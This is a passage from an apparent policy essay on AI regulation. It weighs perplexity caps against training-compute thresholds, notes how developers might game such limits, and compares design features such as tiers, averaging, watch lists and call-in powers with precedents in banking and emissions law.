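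Perplexity doesn't reflect what happens after pre-training, which is much harder to account for. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A perplexity threshold set just beyond GPT-4 would have missed nearly everything OpenAI released in those years.

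Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this gap from models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capabilities still improved 52 percent as fast as at the frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. A cap on perplexity might therefore at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov warns that the figure may not hold for the leading companies' private models, particularly if a cap pushed them to focus on other methods.

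Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised that concern in a reply on December 4, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. As Lorica sums up the reply, a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. A company might also game the limit, much as banks do when they shrink their balance sheets for the last days of December. It could take its measurement early, declare pre-training finished, and carry on with much the same training under another name.

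Gaming matters more here because the proposal is for a limit, not a reporting duty. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. A company at such a limit would have to stop, perhaps while a rival caught up. No AI law in force attaches nearly as severe a consequence to crossing a threshold. A company would gain little by manipulating perplexity if it were only a second filter alongside compute. It could be useful in that role long before it was reliable enough to decide who may continue.

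### Where the comparison breaks down

If regulators set a threshold for banks or factories too high, they can lower it after seeing the harm. A factory that then cuts its emissions pollutes less, and a bank that shrinks can do less damage if it fails. Lowering the threshold may come too late for an AI model that has already been published, because anyone can copy, run or alter it, and imposing stricter duties on the developer won't bring the copies back. This is a reason to set the first filter low and keep the duties attached to it cheap to comply with.

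Harm can also occur before a company reaches a threshold. Revenue and users reach one only after a product succeeds, and the counts lag further behind, as they did with ChatGPT's search function. But a company can use a powerful model internally, or have it stolen, before it has any customers. Training compute is the exception because a developer knows the approximate figure in advance, as with a factory's potential to emit.

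Finally, there are very few companies, so a regulator could examine a dozen AI developers one by one. But the US stability council's record shows that even when regulators can judge companies individually, they may be unwilling to do so or unable to defend their decisions in court.

### Which design features transfer?

Some remedies for other thresholds don't fit training compute. Averaging stops a bank from shrinking for one day to get under a threshold, but training compute only accumulates, so a developer has no low point to choose and a model can't fall back below the threshold. An exit rule therefore matters only if regulators move the threshold, excuse a model, or use a figure that can fall, such as revenue.

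The EU's power to designate a model below the threshold fits better, but it depends on having information about such models. US authorities could always challenge small mergers, but they rarely did so once firms stopped reporting them. A watch list could supply the information. If developers had to register models above, say, half the threshold, the Commission would know which ones to examine.

| Feature | In AI law | Strength of the precedent |
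|---|---|---|
| Tiers | EU: basic duties for all general-purpose models, more for those with systemic risk. California: more duties above $500 million in revenue | Moderate. Fewer US banks cluster where a tier only tightens existing duties, but the numbers are small |
| Averaging | None. California uses one year's revenue | Strong for banks, but irrelevant to compute |
| Aggregation | EU and California: later training counts as well as pre-training. California: affiliates' revenue counts too | Strong when one company owns all the parts, weak when it doesn't |
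| Watch list | None, though EU developers must give notice once they know a model will cross | Weak. Ofcom's list dates only from July 2026 |
| Exit rule | EU: a developer can ask for a new assessment six months after designation. California: the extra duties depend on the previous year's revenue | Moderate. The five-year rule for US greenhouse gas reports removes most of the gain from dipping below the line, but nobody has measured its effect |
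| Delegated revision | EU: the Commission can change the number. California: an agency can only recommend changes | Strong. The Supreme Court stopped EPA from replacing numbers that Congress had fixed |
| Call-in | EU: the Commission can designate a model below the number. California: none | Moderate. It has worked for large, visible cases such as Apple's iPadOS, but not for small mergers that nobody reports |
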